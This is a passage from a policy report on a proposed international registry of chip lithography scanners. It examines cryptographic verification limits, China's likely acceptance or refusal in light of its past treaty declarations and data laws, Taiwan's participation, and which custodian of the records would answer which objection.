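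*MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, Lipnick and colleagues, 2025) describes another Stimson Center ledger, for tracking trade in the chemicals that the OPCW monitors. MATCH stands for Monitoring and Tracking Chemicals and is unrelated to the MATCH Act, the American bill on chipmaking equipment. The OPCW told the researchers that 75% of the larger declared transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in 2023 showed discrepancies. Common causes include misplaced decimal points, different rounding rules and shipments that companies cancelled after getting a permit. States declare only yearly totals for each chemical and country, so officials can take more than a year to find the cause of a discrepancy.

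MATCH 2.0 would show both companies the details of each sale, so that they could correct mistakes before governments added up the totals. So far, people have tested it only with invented countries and companies, and three of the report's authors work for the firms that built it. But the problem it addresses is real and would be worse in a sealed registry. The OPCW found the discrepancies because it could read both sides' declarations. If each side had sealed its own, an honest mistake that broke no rule could have gone unnoticed for years. The buyer and seller of a scanner should therefore be able to read each other's entries for that sale, even if nobody else can.

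### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof covers only the data that a government enters. If the authority records scanner 4417 at fab B when the machine is in a secret fab, the proof will still be valid as long as the dates and codes are plausible. Perry and Zhukov answer that governments have strong reasons to keep accurate warhead databases, since a mistake could lead to a lost or stolen weapon. They add that foreign intelligence might expose false records. The argument is weaker for scanners, because theft by terrorists is not a concern and a government that wanted to hide five machines would have to falsify only five histories.

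A machine that the government never declared has no history in the ledger, so every proof there could be valid while a secret fab ran 20 unregistered scanners. The serial-number check would catch undeclared imports if the exporter's list was complete, but it would not catch machines built at home.

The ledger can also hide only so much, because satellites can already see large fabs and challenges gradually reveal the rest. Suppose China has 340 immersion scanners and a rival opens the site field of 20 randomly chosen entries every six months. After five years, the rival would have learned the locations of about 150 different machines. Most of those scanners would still be in the same fab, whereas warheads move often, so old answers about them soon lose their value. A scanner treaty should therefore allow fewer challenges than a warhead treaty, or let only the secretariat see the answers.

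The type of proof that Perry and Zhukov use also needs a trusted setup. Before anyone can make a proof, somebody has to generate public parameters from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could undetectably forge proofs of false statements. The usual remedy is for several parties to take turns adding a secret number of their own and then destroying it. The result is safe if at least one party is honest, so the United States and China could each trust a setup they had taken part in.

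These parameters work for only one set of rules. The parties would have to repeat the setup whenever they added a field or changed a rule, and either power could delay the change by refusing to take part. Some newer kinds of proof need no trusted setup. They are larger, but the extra size would hardly matter at 60,000 entries a year.

A registry that lasted 30 years would also have to allow for quantum computers. A powerful enough one could forge these zkSNARKs and open a Pedersen commitment to a false number, so the parties would need to replace the proofs in time. It could not use the old proofs or commitments to uncover the hidden data, because their secrecy does not depend on how hard a calculation is.

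Sealed records are least useful when a treaty collapses. After Russia stopped sharing data under New START, the United States still had the last full Russian list. With a sealed ledger, it would have had only hashes and a few opened fields. Philippe and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a country can leave failed talks with its secrets intact, but it would be a serious loss for a government that had relied on the registry. The parties could split the key to each country's records among six governments, so that any four could open them if the country withdrew. But four governments could also open them secretly while the treaty was still in force, and a country willing to take that risk might be just as willing to trust a secretariat with the records.

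## Whether China would accept the registry

Sealed records could keep the details of a Chinese fab from the United States, but China would still have to accept an official count showing that other countries have hundreds of EUV scanners and it has none. No government has proposed a scanner registry, so Beijing has had no reason to take a position on one. The best guide to how it would respond is what it would gain and lose, and how it has behaved under other arrangements that involve declarations.

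### China's position in lithography

Most of China's entries would be imported DUV scanners. Estimates of their number vary, partly because people count different things. The December Hindustan Times article's estimate of at least 340 probably covers only immersion scanners. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* gives about 180 DUV imports between 2021 and 2024. The two figures are compatible if the 180 are also immersion scanners, since the American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 of those in 2024 alone.

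Shen Bo, ASML's manager for China, gave a much larger number, about 1,400 ASML lithography and metrology machines in the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*. Metrology machines measure what a scanner has printed. He also expected DUV installations to reach 600 by the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether this was a total or an addition. Some of the scanners belong to Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, which have fabs in China, so a registry would have to distinguish machines in China from machines owned by Chinese companies.

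China would have no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine from ASML to declare, but Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a Chinese-built prototype that fills almost a whole factory floor in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. A team of former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025. By December it could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The account relies on anonymous sources, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to it.

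Negotiators would have to decide whether a machine that has never made a chip counts as a scanner. If the treaty covered every scanner able to print chips of the 28 nm generation or newer, China could argue that such a machine does not qualify.

The remaining entries would be scanners from China's own makers. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that Aishengna, the state-owned maker of immersion scanners, was founded in August 2023 and has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital. It has taken in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. Its first customers are reportedly SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker CXMT. The company's scanner still needs testing and remains far behind ASML's.

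### How much of this is public

ASML's *Annual Report 2025* records sales of 48 EUV and 279 DUV systems worldwide in 2025, compared with 44 and 374 in 2024. Caixin Global (2026) puts China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at 33%, while the count given earlier is 29.1%. The difference may depend on whether service income is included. Neither share gives a reliable estimate of how many machines China bought, because Chinese customers are not allowed to buy EUV systems and so buy a different mix from other customers.

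Chinese trade statistics are more precise. The customs office publishes the number and value of imported lithography machines each month, by country of origin. According to press reports of the November 2023 figures, 16 machines worth about $763 million arrived from the Netherlands. The average price of about $48 million suggests that most were immersion scanners. The statistics do not show which fab received each machine, and they leave out machines built in China and moves within the country.

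| What the registry would show | What outsiders already know | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Imported immersion scanners | Rough totals from sales and customs data | The exact number, and the fab that has each machine |
| EUV scanners from ASML | None, according to ASML | Confirmation by inspectors |
| Chinese-built immersion scanners | Reported plans for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 | How many fabs have received them and use them |
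| The EUV prototype | What anonymous sources have told reporters | Its exact site, its condition and the origin of its parts |

China would therefore give away little by admitting that it is behind. Disclosing the details in the right-hand column would hurt it more, because a rival could act on them.

### The case for refusal

Chinese officials have good reason to expect Washington to use the registry to tighten export controls. The American Enterprise Institute used its estimate of China's fleet to argue for an end to servicing. It also complained that American rules depend heavily on a blacklist of companies, so buyers not on it can legally acquire advanced scanners. A registry that recorded owners and sites would identify those buyers.

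The status and service fields would be just as useful to Washington. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and another memory-chip maker, YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that without ASML's maintenance, the share of working chips from Chinese fabs would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. If the registry showed which machines were in storage and when an engineer last serviced each of the others, American officials could check both estimates and would know how long China could withstand a ban and which fab it would hurt first.

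Serial numbers could expose China's suppliers. According to Reuters, the builders of the EUV prototype salvaged parts from older ASML machines and used restricted components from Nikon and Canon, sometimes obtaining them through intermediaries who hid the final buyer. About 100 recent graduates take apart components from DUV and EUV machines to learn how to copy them. An accurate registry would list the serial numbers of major parts, which an investigator could use to trace a part to the machine it came from and the dealer who sold it. China might also have to account for imported scanners that its engineers had dismantled.

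China could also object on military grounds. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that IAEA inspectors had visited for years. China's foreign ministry condemned the American strikes and pointed out that the sites were under IAEA safeguards. A Chinese general could reasonably conclude that declaring a site and admitting inspectors does not protect it from attack.

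China might also worry that the registry, which only records how many scanners each country has, would lead to a treaty that froze those numbers and left China without EUV. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, a precedent for such limits, set the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan accepted the smaller share, came to resent it, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

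How much a freeze would cost China depends on how soon it could otherwise catch up. The AI Futures Project uses ASML's history as a yardstick. It matches a Chinese machine of 2025 to the ASML machine it most resembles, then assumes that China will need as long as ASML did to reach large-scale use:

$$T = 2025 + (M - E)$$

Here E is the year of the equivalent ASML machine and M is the year ASML or its customer reached the milestone. The forecast compares Yuliangsheng's immersion prototype with ASML's machines of 2007. ASML had a scanner capable of 7 nm production in 2015, and TSMC began producing 7 nm chips in 2018, which gives a range of 2033 to 2036 for China. A second method, comparing the whole industry's development in China and abroad, gives 2032 to 2038.

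| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7 nm production in 2032–2038 | Large-scale 5 nm production in 2037–2044 |
| UBS, a Swiss bank | High-volume production of machines in about 2028–2031 | Unlikely before the late 2030s |
| People close to the prototype | None given | Working chips by 2030, against an official goal of 2028 |

The UBS forecast comes from TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The forecasts are closer than they look, because a maker can produce machines for years before fabs rely on them. The AI Futures Project's method also rests on the history of a single company, which had to try approaches that China already knows to avoid. Chinese commentators are more optimistic. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, Global Times, 2026) quotes the industry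 analyst Xiang Ligang, who expects domestic lithography to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030. An official who believed him would want to delay any freeze until then.

China might not welcome even accurate news of its progress. Huawei, which helps run the EUV project, keeps its teams isolated from one another, and some recruits reportedly work under false names. A verified count would show Washington whether that effort was succeeding, and so whether to tighten its controls. Investors would want the figures too. When news of the first five immersion scanners came out, ASML's American-listed shares lost about $44 billion in market value, according to Capacity, although five machines are less than 4% of what ASML can make in a year.

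### The case for acceptance

China would receive a lot of information in return. By ASML's count, all of its working EUV machines are outside China. A registry that covered every member on equal terms would give China verified figures for TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron. If China feared that the United States and its allies were secretly expanding their capacity to make AI chips, it would have no better way to check than the registry.

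American analysts would still probably learn more from China's entries than Chinese analysts would from America's. TSMC and its competitors are listed companies that announce most new fabs years in advance, while SMIC publishes its total capacity but not how much of it makes 7 nm chips.

A credible count could also protect China from false accusations, such as the American claim in 2026 that China might have an ASML EUV machine. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some people in the industry ridiculed the claim, but neither ASML nor China could disprove it with evidence that Washington was bound to accept.

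China could demand equal authority as a condition of joining. The MIRI draft would provide this by giving China a veto in the Executive Council. Equality is also a constant theme of Chinese AI policy. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing published in October 2023, claims an equal right for all countries to develop and use AI and opposes technological monopolies. In July 2025, China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

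Access to equipment would be worth even more. A treaty could guarantee parts and maintenance for every registered DUV scanner. China would no longer need to fear a servicing ban, and owners would have a strong reason to register their machines. ASML's engineers would continue to visit, so the service records would stay up to date. Earlier treaties have offered similar bargains. The NPT promises peaceful nuclear technology to countries that forgo nuclear weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to trade the most dangerous chemicals with non-members.

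This would keep China's fabs running, which supporters of a servicing ban want to prevent. Their objection would be weaker if the treaty also limited what the fabs could make.

China also has minerals to trade. It suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which industry needs for electronics, but only until late November 2026. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that month against new American chip rules. China might gain some access to scanner parts by promising steady mineral supplies, though Washington has so far treated lithography as a matter of security, not trade.

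### How China has treated other declarations

China has accepted some reporting duties, limited others and abandoned a few.

| Arrangement | What China has reported | Limits and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA voluntary-offer agreement, in force since 1989 | Civil nuclear plants that it chooses to list | It can remove a plant, and the IAEA inspects only a few |
| Additional Protocol, in force since 2002 | Mainly nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons | Much narrower than the IAEA's model text |
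| Guidelines on civil plutonium, 1997 | Yearly stocks, which the IAEA publishes | No report for any year after 2016 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | Its chemical industry, on the same terms as other members | The United States has doubts about past and possible military work |
| UN Register of Conventional Arms, since 1992 | Imports and exports of major weapons | No reports for 1997 to 2005 |
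| Nuclear warheads | No numbers | No treaty requires them |

China's nuclear agreements are a weak guide to whether it would accept the registry because, as a recognised nuclear power, it offered them voluntarily. It brought an Additional Protocol into force before the other four recognised nuclear powers did. But a registry on similar terms would let China choose which fabs to list, making it useless for counting scanners. The United States also has a voluntary-offer agreement, so both countries might find such loose terms attractive.

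China's declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention are the best evidence that it would accept a registry. China has one of the world's largest chemical industries, has hosted hundreds of OPCW inspections, and submits declarations that the United States and every other member can read. But China had something to gain from joining, because the convention obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. China also had no technological inferiority to hide, and its chemical companies did not depend on a single foreign supplier that Washington was trying to cut off.

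China stopped reporting its plutonium stocks without a public dispute. It last reported about 41 kilograms, for the end of 2016, when it was building reactors and reprocessing plants that could produce much more. Other governments have complained, but they can't compel China to report because the guidelines are voluntary. China could likewise stop reporting to a scanner registry just as its production became significant, unless the treaty required reports and let inspectors visit the factory.

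China stopped reporting to the UN arms register more because of a dispute over Taiwan's status than out of a desire for secrecy. It had reported its arms trade each year until the United States began to include weapons sales to Taiwan in its own reports. Beijing regards Taiwan as a province and the sales as illegal, and it said that listing them in a register of trade between states was unacceptable. China withheld its figures for nine years and resumed reporting in 2007, after the United States had stopped listing the sales.

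China's silence about its warheads is more deliberate. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 600 in 2024, several thousand fewer than the United States or Russia. When the United States invited China to join arms control talks in 2020, the senior diplomat Fu Cong replied that China would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level. Wu Riqiang, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, argued in 2013 that China deters an attack partly because a rival cannot be sure of destroying every weapon. Disclosing how many warheads it has would reduce that doubt.

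Uncertainty about its scanners may help China in a similar way to uncertainty about a nuclear arsenal, although scanners do not deter a nuclear attack. If American officials do not know how many machines China has in storage, they cannot tell how well a ban on sales would work. This argument weakens as China's own production grows, because China will then depend less on the stockpile.

China's record on nuclear test bans suggests that it might reject a scanner treaty while it has no EUV machines and sign a very similar one once it has them. In 1963 it denounced a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, which it called an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to preserve their monopoly. It tested its first bomb the next year. In 1996, two months after its last test, China signed a ban on all nuclear tests, though it has not ratified the treaty.

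### Chinese law on sending data abroad

Chinese law restricts the export of data that the authorities consider important to national security or the economy. Under the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and the Data Security Law of 2021, a company generally has to pass a security assessment before sending such "important data" abroad. Since 2024, companies have had to treat data as important only if the authorities have told them or announced that it is, but scanner records from an advanced fab would be an obvious candidate for that designation.

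Article 36 of the Data Security Law is stricter. It forbids companies in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official permission, with fines of up to 5 million yuan (about $740,000). A fab that let ASML forward its records to Dutch customs officers could break this rule. Officials could also classify the records as state secrets, and an employee who then passed them on might go to prison.

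These laws restrict companies much more than they restrict the Chinese government. Article 36 requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties that China has joined, or on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. The law would not stop the government from collecting the records itself and sending them to a secretariat, as it does with chemical declarations. China could cite its data laws to refuse, but it could also satisfy them by approving the treaty.

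People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) explains that the State Council, China's cabinet, also issued newer rules on foreign jurisdiction on 7 April 2026. They allow countermeasures against foreign laws that reach into China in breach of international law and harm its sovereignty, security or development. A registry based on American or Dutch orders to ASML could provoke such measures, but one based on a treaty that China had ratified should not.

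### How Taiwan could take part

A registry without Taiwan would leave out TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. China would insist that Taiwan's participation not imply that the island is a state. Taiwan would want assurance that its records would not reach the Chinese military.

The IAEA has managed the first problem since 1971, when it took over safeguards in Taiwan under an agreement with the United States and the government in Taipei. That December the agency recognised Beijing as the government of China. It has kept inspecting Taiwan's nuclear plants but treats its contacts there as non-governmental, and its annual safeguards statement refers to "Taiwan, China". China had a strong interest in letting this continue, since Taiwan was secretly working towards a nuclear weapon until American pressure ended the programme in 1988.

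The United States was part of the arrangement partly because it supplied nuclear material and equipment to Taiwan. The Netherlands could take that role for scanners. It could make registration a condition of each export licence, and TSMC would then report to a secretariat under an agreement with both the Dutch government and the authorities in Taipei. Beijing might prefer this to another arrangement that includes Washington.

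Some other organisations admit Taiwan under other names. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2002, a month after China, as a "separate customs territory", and takes part in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum as "Chinese Taipei". The OPCW has no comparable arrangement. Taiwan is outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its large chemical industry sends the OPCW no declarations.

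Even after agreeing on a suitable name, members would have to decide who may read the entries. If members received each other's declarations, as they do in the OPCW, China would know how many scanners were in each Taiwanese fab, which could help it plan a blockade or a war. Taiwan would probably insist that the secretariat withhold Taiwanese entries from every member, and China could then demand the same for its own.

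Taiwan is a sensitive subject at the highest level. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump at their 19 November meeting that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan. According to the Chinese account, Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. After its experience with the UN arms register, China would carefully check every heading and footnote in a draft registry.

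### The AI dialogue and the chip controls

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the next round of talks was due in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording.

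The agenda of the US-China AI dialogue is narrow so far. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, he announced that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither statement mentions an inventory of chips or chipmaking machines.

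Even the incident channel needs some of the groundwork for a registry. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. He expected the channel's survival to depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A scanner registry would have much more information to protect, because it would cover an entire industry rather than a single failure.

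The United States has tightened its chip controls during these talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called this "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to People's Daily Online. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced.

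Guo had earlier spoken much more warmly about the dialogue itself. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he describes it as based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and calls for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. So Chinese officials support talks on AI safety but oppose controls on chips. A scanner registry would involve both, and China would probably demand some relief from the controls before discussing it.

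Negotiators have little time. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the current US-China trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, has suggested that September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

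### Which custodian answers which objection

Some of China's objections depend on who holds the records. Others concern the treaty itself, and no custodian can remove them.

| China's objection | Custodian that helps most | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Washington would use the list to tighten controls | A secretariat that shows no entries to members, or a national authority with sealed records | Published totals and leaks |
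| An enemy could use it to choose targets | A national authority that keeps the sites at home | Inspectors gradually learn them |
| It would expose the prototype and domestic makers | A national authority with sealed records | Inspectors must see the machines at some point |
| Data would leave China under foreign law | A national authority | ASML's delivery records are already abroad |
| Taiwan would appear as a state | A secretariat | A dispute over the name |
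| It would fix China's inferior position | None | The treaty's limits decide this |

A national authority does well in this table because it lets the Chinese government control what leaves the country. American negotiators would distrust it for the same reason, and the secretariat would need strong inspection rights to make up for that.

A secretariat modeled on the IAEA, which keeps most details from other governments, would suit China better than one modeled on the OPCW. China would probably also ask for senior posts for its nationals and a link to the United Nations. It might object to headquarters in The Hague, because the Netherlands, which is home to ASML and licenses its exports, would then also host the secretariat.

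ASML would be the hardest custodian for China to accept, though the Dutch government follows Washington less closely than Chinese officials might fear. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" in December. But the country had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chips and AI, in June. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) lists Japan and South Korea among the members and describes the group's aim as setting common standards to counterbalance China's influence. The home governments of ASML, Nikon and Canon therefore belong to a group that China sees as directed against it. China might still tolerate ASML's delivery list as a check on its own declaration, because the Netherlands can consult that list whether or not China agrees.

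A direct exchange of records with Washington would respect China's wish to be treated as an equal. But it would also give every entry to the government most likely to use it against Chinese companies, and it would leave Taiwan without a role.

### Whether Washington would accept the same terms

The United States has usually accepted inspections with exceptions for itself. Its voluntary-offer agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1980, excludes activities of direct national security significance, and so does its Additional Protocol. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. China could ask for the same provisions in a scanner treaty, and the right to refuse an inspection would help it hide a prototype if it had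 one.

American companies such as Intel and Micron would also object to a foreign inspector, possibly a Chinese one, learning how many hours their scanners ran. Some American fabs also make chips for the armed forces. If Washington demanded an exemption for those fabs, Beijing could claim one for every fab that supplied the Chinese military, which might include SMIC's.

The current administration also dislikes international oversight of AI. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control the technology centrally. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999 and has not approved it since.

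Washington might be more willing to accept a registry if it could read China's entries, as it could under the MIRI draft. But with reciprocal access, Beijing could also read the entries for American and Taiwanese fabs. A secretariat could keep its files closed to protect both sides' entries. Washington would then learn only whether China had complied, and American officials have seldom been satisfied with that in arms control.

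The United States also could not offer an equal exchange on its own, because most of the EUV machines China would want to know about belong to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked chip companies for details of their stocks, orders and customers. The request was voluntary and came from a friendly government, but it caused an outcry in South Korea and Taiwan, and TSMC withheld data on individual customers. Taiwan and South Korea would have to persuade the same companies to report to a body with Chinese members, and both governments would probably ask the United States for security guarantees first.
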